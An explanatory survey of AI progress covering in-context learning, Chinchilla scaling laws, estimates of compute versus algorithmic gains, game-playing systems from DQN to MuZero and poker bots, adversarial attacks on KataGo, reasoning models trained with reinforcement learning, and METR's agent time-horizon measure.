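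Most of GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 on CoQA came without any examples in its prompt, so its size and training contributed more to that improvement than the examples did. But larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones did. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, including one on whether one sentence follows from another.

### Why in-context learning was a change in kind

In engineering terms, GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mostly in size, but the work needed to add a task changed more fundamentally. Suppose a shop wants to sort complaints into "delivery", "billing" and "faulty goods". With fine-tuning, an engineer collects perhaps thousands of labelled complaints, runs more training and stores the new weights. With in-context learning, an employee pastes a few labelled complaints into the input, followed by the new one. The weights stay the same, so the same model can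 translate a contract for someone else a moment later.

A model's ability to learn from examples in its input is evidence of a move toward generality, because a new kind of task needs so little new engineering. But the model loses what it learned from those examples when the next user starts with an empty input, a limitation that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares to long-term memory loss.

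The model may have already learned to sort complaints during pre-training, in which case the examples teach it nothing and only indicate which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks or "simply recognizes patterns seen during training".

Pure retrieval does not easily explain some later results, such as the video model that used examples to apply a made-up rule for scrambling colours. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that learn by trial and error within their input. Their weights are frozen, but they get better at a new task as the record of their attempts grows, even when the task is drastically different from those in pre-training. Memorised solutions to the old tasks could not produce that improvement.

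But in-context learning depends heavily on pre-training. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that in-context learning cannot work if the new task is totally unrelated to the pre-training tasks. Controlled experiments reviewed in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) show that it is very sensitive to the choice of training data.

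These findings are consistent if the model acquires a general procedure for learning from examples during pre-training, and that procedure works on some new tasks but not others. Someone who has learned several card games learns another quickly, partly by recognising familiar rules and partly by learning new ones, but this experience would help less with learning to swim.

Models also differ in how they use examples. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts in which the answer to a nearby example conflicted with the answer that followed from the rule. About a third favoured the copied answer, a few favoured neither, and the rest favoured the rule-based answer. A test in which both answers agree would hide this difference, so a high score with examples in the input is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. This may not matter to a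 shop that only needs its complaints to reach the right department.

### Scaling laws

Making models larger was a reasonable bet because their prediction error had been falling smoothly as size increased. In 2020 an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan described this pattern with power laws. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much computation make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers broadly followed this advice, training both GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about 300 billion tokens.

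Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a poor use of compute. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the final loss:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since many sentences have more than one reasonable continuation. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training data. The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

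Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of data takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model or use more data. To test their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much data.

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
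| Parameters ($N$) | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens ($D$) | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Unavoidable error ($E$) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from limited size ($A/N^{\alpha}$) | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Error from limited data ($B/D^{\beta}$) | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss ($L$) | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters reduce the error by 0.03, but its smaller training set adds almost 0.09, so its total error is 0.05 higher. By the same formula, closing that gap would have required training Gopher on about 750 billion tokens, which is two and a half times as much data and compute. In practice, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and beat Gopher by more than 7 points.

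The constants in Chinchilla's published formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They noticed that the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had used 20. The DeepMind team confirmed that a software setting had stopped the fitting too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error.

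With the corrected constants, the predicted losses are about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but by less than half the original margin, and Gopher would need 1.8 times as much data to match it. The new fit also agrees with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues had supported with two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this recommendation holds under various changes to the analysis. The exact formula is less settled, and *Skaling* (2026) mostly gets lower prediction errors with a modified version.

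Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. This is consistent with the scaling law, which minimises the loss for a given training budget but excludes the cost of running the model. A company with many users also has to pay that cost, and it is lower for a small model with extra training.

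Scaling laws make part of the progress since 2020 look predictable. But they predict the average error on text, and useful abilities may not all improve smoothly even if that error falls smoothly.

### How much came from compute

The compute used to train AI systems grew rapidly. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly as fast as computer chips improved. Since then it has doubled about every six months, which is a fourfold increase each year. Chips did not improve that fast, so developers must have been using more of them or running them for longer.

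Sevilla and colleagues also found a new group of large-scale systems that began in late 2015 with the Go program AlphaGo. These used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the trend for other systems, presumably because large companies had started to pay for them.

If the unusually large systems form a separate group, investment jumped at just the time when people often date a shift in AI. But the evidence for a separate group is thin. Sevilla and colleagues picked its members by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. Their main estimate for the group rests on 16 systems, and the trend for ordinary-sized systems continued unchanged. Sevilla and colleagues say they are "not confident" in the distinction. The acceleration around 2010 is much clearer in their data.

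### How much came from better methods

Better methods allow a developer to reach the same loss with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They adapted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues so that parameters and data count for more in later years. For parameters, the adjustment is

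$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}$$

where $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year and $a$ is the rate of improvement. They made the same kind of adjustment for data.

The compute needed to train a language model to a given performance is estimated to halve about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a model takes 1,000 units of compute to train today, an equally good one would take about 350 units a year from now. Over the nine years from 2014, the estimated reduction is about 22,000-fold. The compute used for training grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the combined growth in compute and efficiency on a logarithmic scale. A separate calculation attributed 60% to 95% of the performance gains to scaling.

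By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of progress in methods. That would be a moderate jump, but the uncertainty is large. The range runs from 3 to 46 times, or about 14 months to almost four years of progress. When the researchers tested whether progress sped up after various dates, only the start of 2017 stood out clearly, and they did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up.

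Nobody had observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, and researchers had trouble finding one in later experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most individual improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but a direct comparison found it only 7.9 times as efficient, apparently because some of the improvements do the same job.

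They attribute the missing gains to the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale because an LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to the compute of leading models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain from balancing model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The smaller improvements together contributed a 2.6-fold gain, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold.

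On this account, progress in methods looks "more punctuated than smooth", and two changes account for most of it. As others have pointed out, that conclusion goes far beyond the experiments.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes the method as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of compute. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters. Better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap.

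Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), contrasting Llama 2, which was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, because both reduce the amount of data a model needs.

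For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models, pairing published model designs and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Models trained on a collection rich in patents and computer code did badly on them, so some of the measured gain reflects how closely the training text resembled the test. Patel also cautions that newer designs may have helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from failing, which experiments on small models cannot show.

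Estimates of the overall pace remain very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates annual efficiency gains of 4 or 5 times, depending on the model family used for calibration, with ranges that start at 1 or 2 and extend to 10. Several well-known estimates agree on a halving time of six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one of them concerns the cost of running models, not training them. Epoch AI found published estimates and error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300 times per year. Most of this work leaves out the reinforcement learning that later produced reasoning models.

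Whether the gains came mainly from compute or from ideas affects what kind of shift this was. If compute produced most of them, the loss fell along a fairly predictable curve, and the unusual event was the decision to spend so much. If most came from a few ideas, the change of method in 2017 has a better claim to be a turning point. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the two are hard to separate. They estimate that, at small scale, better methods gave a total gain of only about 20 times, less than a decade of improvement in chips would provide. A laboratory that compared the designs on a small budget would have seen a useful improvement, but the much larger advantage appeared only when companies paid for enough compute.

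## How did machines learn to decide in games?

Each move in a game changes every position that follows, whereas misreading one photograph does not affect the next. The player also may not find out until the end whether a move was good. Researchers can study such decisions easily in games because a computer can play them millions of times and keep an exact score. Many of the best-known results came from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014.

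### Learning from the screen

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes how it worked. The program received the last four screen images, the score and little else. A convolutional network turned the images into one number, $Q$, for each available action. $Q$ estimates the total future reward if the program takes that action now and plays well afterwards.

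Q-learning, a method from 1989, improves this estimate by comparing it with a better-informed one made a step later:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current screen, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the next screen. The step size is $\alpha$. The factor $\gamma$, which was 0.99 in DQN, makes later rewards count slightly less. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Suppose the program rates "left" at 2, moves left and gets 1 point for a brick, and the best action on the next screen is rated 3. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the rating of "left" rises by a tenth of the difference, to about 2.2. There are too many possible screens to store a rating for each, so DQN used gradient descent to move the network's output towards the target.

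Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks were often unstable. Successive screens are nearly identical, and the program's own behaviour determines what it sees next. If it starts to favour moving left, most of its new training data will come from the left side of the screen. DQN therefore stored the last million frames and trained on small random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Performance deteriorated severely without it, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. DQN also used an older copy of the network to calculate its targets, so that raising a rating did not immediately raise the target.

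Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with a professional games tester, counting random play as 0% and the tester's score as 100%. DQN reached at least 75% in 29 of the 49 games, and it beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods in 43. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks. But in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things correctly before scoring, it did no better than random play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates success on all 57 games of a larger Atari collection to 2020.

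The researchers used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network from scratch each time. Each network needed about 38 days' worth of play, whereas the human tester had practised for about two hours.

It is also unclear how much of the success was due to deep learning. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) identified assumptions built into DQN's network and used them to design a fixed set of simple features. A program that only added up these features, with a weight on each, performed competitively with DQN. So a good description of the screen accounted for much of DQN's performance, although DQN learned its description, while people had to design the one the simpler program used.

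### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They try to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by enclosing them. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. Chess programs search a limited number of moves deep and then use handcrafted rules to estimate who is ahead, but nobody had found rules that worked well for Go.

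AlphaGo used neural networks instead. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network, which proposes moves, on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against older versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat moves from games it had won. After this training, the copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

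They also trained a value network, which judges positions by predicting who will win. Their first attempt used every position from each human game. Successive positions differ by only one stone and have the same eventual winner, so the network memorised the results of particular games. They fixed this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each.

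A tree search combined the two networks. It explores possible continuations through many simulations, each of which starts from the current position. At every step, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + 5\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is now the average result of the earlier simulations that tried the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, and $N$ is how often the search has tried it. The sum is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is largest for plausible moves that the search has rarely tried.

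Suppose the search has run 64 simulations from a position with two possible moves:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result ($Q$) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Policy network's probability ($P$) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Times tried ($N$) | 59 | 5 |
| Bonus | 5 × 0.85 × 8/60 = 0.57 | 5 × 0.15 × 8/6 = 1.00 |
| Total | 0.97 | 1.10 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has done better so far, because five tries are too few to judge B reliably. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways and takes the average. Suppose the value network outputs 0, meaning an even game, and a much simpler policy quickly plays the game to the end and loses, which counts as −1. Their average of −0.5 lowers B's average result to (5 × 0.1 − 0.5)/6 = 0 and its total to 0.86. The search now returns to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often,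 because a few lucky simulations can distort an average.

The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. The full program also won at least 95% of its games against versions that lacked one of its two kinds of evaluation. AlphaGo's strength therefore came from combining neural networks with search, a much older technique from symbolic AI.

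In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with less thinking time. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1, according to a University of Alberta timeline. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game contradicted centuries of received wisdom. Lee had considered the program "merely a machine" until he saw that move, which he called creative, according to *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Many experts had thought such wins were at least ten years away, but that alone does not show that AlphaGo departed from the trend in computer Go.

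### Removing human knowledge

DeepMind's next three programs each did without something the previous one had needed. AlphaGo Zero, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), learned without human games. It used a single network, starting from random weights, in place of the separate policy and value networks, and it dropped the quick playouts.

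The program learned from its own search. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but a search of 1,600 simulations tries A 400 times and B 1,200 times. The search has in effect corrected the probabilities to 25% and 75%. Training then reduces the error

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $v$ is the network's prediction of the result, $z$ is the actual result, $p$ is the network's probabilities and $\pi$ is the search's. In this example the second part of the error is 0.81, and it falls to 0.56 once the network's probabilities match the search's. A better network then makes the next search stronger, which in turn provides better training targets. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small.)

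AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted human moves better but played worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of play, though not in the order people learn them. It was late to learn "ladders", a way of chasing stones across the board that beginners learn early.

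Search remained essential. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Without search, the program was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

AlphaGo Zero still used some facts about Go, for example that rotating the board does not change who is winning. AlphaZero used no such facts, and it learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used nearly identical settings for all three games but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each. In the final evaluation, published in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the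 rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match was not a clean comparison of their algorithms. The nine hours of chess training also involved more computing than the short time suggests. In the 2017 experiments, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the practice games.

AlphaZero needed the rules of the game because its search used them to work out which position each move led to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) presented MuZero, which learns to predict the consequences of moves instead. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. Another part takes that list and a possible action, and outputs a new list and the expected reward. A third part uses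 any such list to estimate which moves are promising and how well the game will go.

Training only requires the lists to support accurate predictions of rewards, moves and results, so they need not describe the board or screen in full. In Breakout, for example, the lists can omit the colour of the bricks if it doesn't affect the score. MuZero still receives the legal moves for the actual position, but not for the positions it simulates.

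MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times the human score, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of them. Before MuZero, programs that planned ahead had excelled at board games, while programs like DQN, which learn to rate actions without planning ahead, had done best on Atari. Extra search helped MuZero much less on Atari than in Go, possibly because its learned predictions were less accurate there.

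### Hidden cards

All of these programs played games with no hidden cards. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games such as poker. The value of a Go position doesn't depend on what the players believe about each other, but the value of a poker bet depends on which cards the opponent might hold, and the opponent's response depends on what they infer from the bet about the player's own cards. Someone who bets only with strong cards soon gets no calls, so a good player has to bluff sometimes, and unpredictably.

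Programs learn such mixtures through counterfactual regret minimisation. After each practice game, the program calculates how much better each alternative would have done, and adds this to that option's total regret. It then chooses each option in proportion to its total. Suppose it plays rock in its first game of rock-paper-scissors and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, scoring 1 point more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 points more. Next time it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Over many games between two such players, their average strategy approaches one that no opponent can exploit, which in this game is to choose each option a third of the time.

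Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University used this approach for Libratus, which played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It worked out a strategy for a simplified version of the game in advance and calculated finer details during play. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading professionals and finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a compulsory bet), far more than luck could plausibly explain.

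Their later program, Pluribus, played against five professionals at a time. Over 10,000 hands in 2019, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. This is good evidence that it was better than its opponents, but much weaker than the evidence for Libratus. Regret minimisation is also not guaranteed to produce an unbeatable strategy with six players, so the program's success was an experimental result. Neither program used a neural network, so deep learning cannot explain all the progress in games during these years.

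### The amount of practice

Someone who played ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero played in three days. MuZero's best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of non-stop play. Critics of reinforcement learning could reasonably say that these systems made up for slow learning with more practice than any person could get.

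EfficientZero, a program based on MuZero, can learn from far less data. It adds training signals, such as the difference between the list of numbers it predicts for the next screen and the list it computes when that screen arrives. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) tested it on 26 Atari games with two hours of play for each. EfficientZero's median score was 116% of the human score. DQN had scored 96% on the same games with 500 times as much data. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a robot's joint.

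That answers much of the complaint about data, but not all of it. EfficientZero outscored people in only 14 of the 26 games, and the 26 do not include Montezuma's Revenge. It also learned each game from scratch, while the human players already knew that balls bounce and keys open doors.

The more serious limit is that these systems learned each game from scratch, without using what they had learned from one game to learn another faster. The AlphaZero that played chess could not make a legal move in shogi. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that AI systems could master specific skills but often failed on "even slightly modified tasks". AlphaZero was a real advance in reducing the engineering needed for each new task, since its designers hardly had to change anything. But they reused a training method, whereas a language model can reuse the same trained weights on a new task.

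### How to beat a superhuman program

A program that beats every professional can still lose to a bad player who knows how to exploit its weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. Their adversary had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's weights. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

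The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play much better than any human. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. More search helps, but even with 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

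One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had practised more, and tried two others:

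- **More practice on ring positions.** A new adversary won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The resulting program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against. A newly trained adversary, using less than 5% as much compute as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move.
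- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer for images, but ring attacks still beat it.

The defences did make attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched more, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. But Go should be a favourable case for defence, because the rules are fixed, the attacker can only place stones or pass, and a novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an opponent with the same blind spot will never exploit it. A rating based on ordinary games also fails to detect the weakness, so it measures how well a program usually plays but gives little information about its worst mistakes.

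### Beyond the board

The game programs showed that trial and error, usually combined with search, can produce better decisions than the best human experts make, even without examples from those experts. MuZero showed that a program can plan without being given the rules. However, every one of these games supplied an exact score and allowed almost unlimited practice. A doctor can't try a million treatments on the same patient, and there is no exact score for the tact of a business letter. The results left open how a machine could learn to make good decisions when practice is limited, the goal is hard to score and the next task differs from the last.

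## How did language models become agents?

Language models began with an advantage over AlphaZero because pre-training had already exposed them to law, cookery, chess and computer code. But GPT-3 could only continue a text, so it could not run a program, look at the result and try again. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem before answering, and connected them to software that carries out the commands they write.

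### Learning from checked answers

A language model can often solve a harder problem if it writes out intermediate steps, because everything it writes becomes input for the next token. To give the product of 17 and 24 immediately, it has to do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add the two. Models learned some of this from human writing, but people rarely publish their false starts, so there were few examples of noticing a mistake and going back.

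Reinforcement learning can supply that practice wherever a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. A language model trained in this way to work through intermediate steps is called a reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a fairly simple recipe, group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts the same problem $G$ times, the checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the attempt's advantage is

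$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full method also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, and the model makes four attempts. In three of them, it adds the number of multiples of 3, which is 33, to the number of multiples of 5, which is 20, and answers 53. In the other, it also subtracts the six numbers counted twice, such as 15 and 30, and gets the right answer, 47. That attempt gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.43,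 or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. After the update, the model is a little more likely to check for double counting.

If two of the next four attempts are right, each correct one has an advantage of only 1, because success is no longer unusual. Once all four are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing more from the problem. The same happens if all four are wrong. Similarly, DQN got stuck on Montezuma's Revenge because it almost never reached a reward by accident. Pre-training makes the method practical for mathematics because the model can already solve some problems some of the time. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution.

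The reward applies to the whole attempt, and the formula doesn't check the reasoning, so a model that reaches the correct answer, 47, through two errors that cancel out gets full credit. With enough problems, sound methods should still earn the reward more often than lucky ones.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%, with one attempt at each problem. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI published few details of the training, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning rather than other differences between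 the models.

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reported a cleaner comparison, in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model without first showing it any worked solutions. Accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its steps, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and a required format. This version, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. The released model, R1, was also trained on some worked examples, received further training, and scored 79.8%.

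The training method was only partly new. AlphaGo's policy network had also learned first from human examples and then from reinforcement learning that favoured moves from games it won. The new step was applying this sequence to a model that already had broad knowledge.

### The agent loop

An agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. Developers turn a language model into an agent by putting it in a harness, software that supplies its memory, tools and inputs. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its invoices show the wrong date. The model writes a command to run the invoicing program's tests. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The output shows that one test failed, so the model opens the relevant file, changes a line and runs the tests again. It continues until it decides the job is finished or reaches a limit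 on time or tokens.

DQN went through much the same loop, taking in a screen image and choosing from a fixed list of joystick moves. A language model instead writes its actions as text, so the same model can use a search engine in one task and a spreadsheet in the next.

Small error rates matter much more in a loop than in a single answer. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. An agent with a 1% error rate has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles that to 138. Improvements that look tiny on a single-step test can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.

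Real agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing the 100-step task is back to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) credited recent progress mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

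### Measuring the length of tasks

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the most widely used measure of this progress, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They used tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and added 66 new short ones. The tasks took people between about a second and about 16 hours.

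METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task had about four attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR records two hours.

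The models then attempt the same tasks, six times each in the current procedure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, $p$, to the task's length, $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how capable the model is, and $\beta$ is how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when $p$ is 50%, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For the 80% horizon, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, which gives a shorter time.

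GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report that a forum user posted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56, so the odds of success fall by a little over 40% each time the task doubles in length. On an 8-hour task, GPT-5 would succeed about 26% of the time.

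The gap between the two horizons also shows that failures depend partly on the task, not only on chance. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. Tasks that take people the same time differ a lot in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, the only group where running it again would help.

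The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time that an AI can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A long task might be debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault.

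### From seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of a few seconds. METR's later estimates rise quickly, and so does their uncertainty:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
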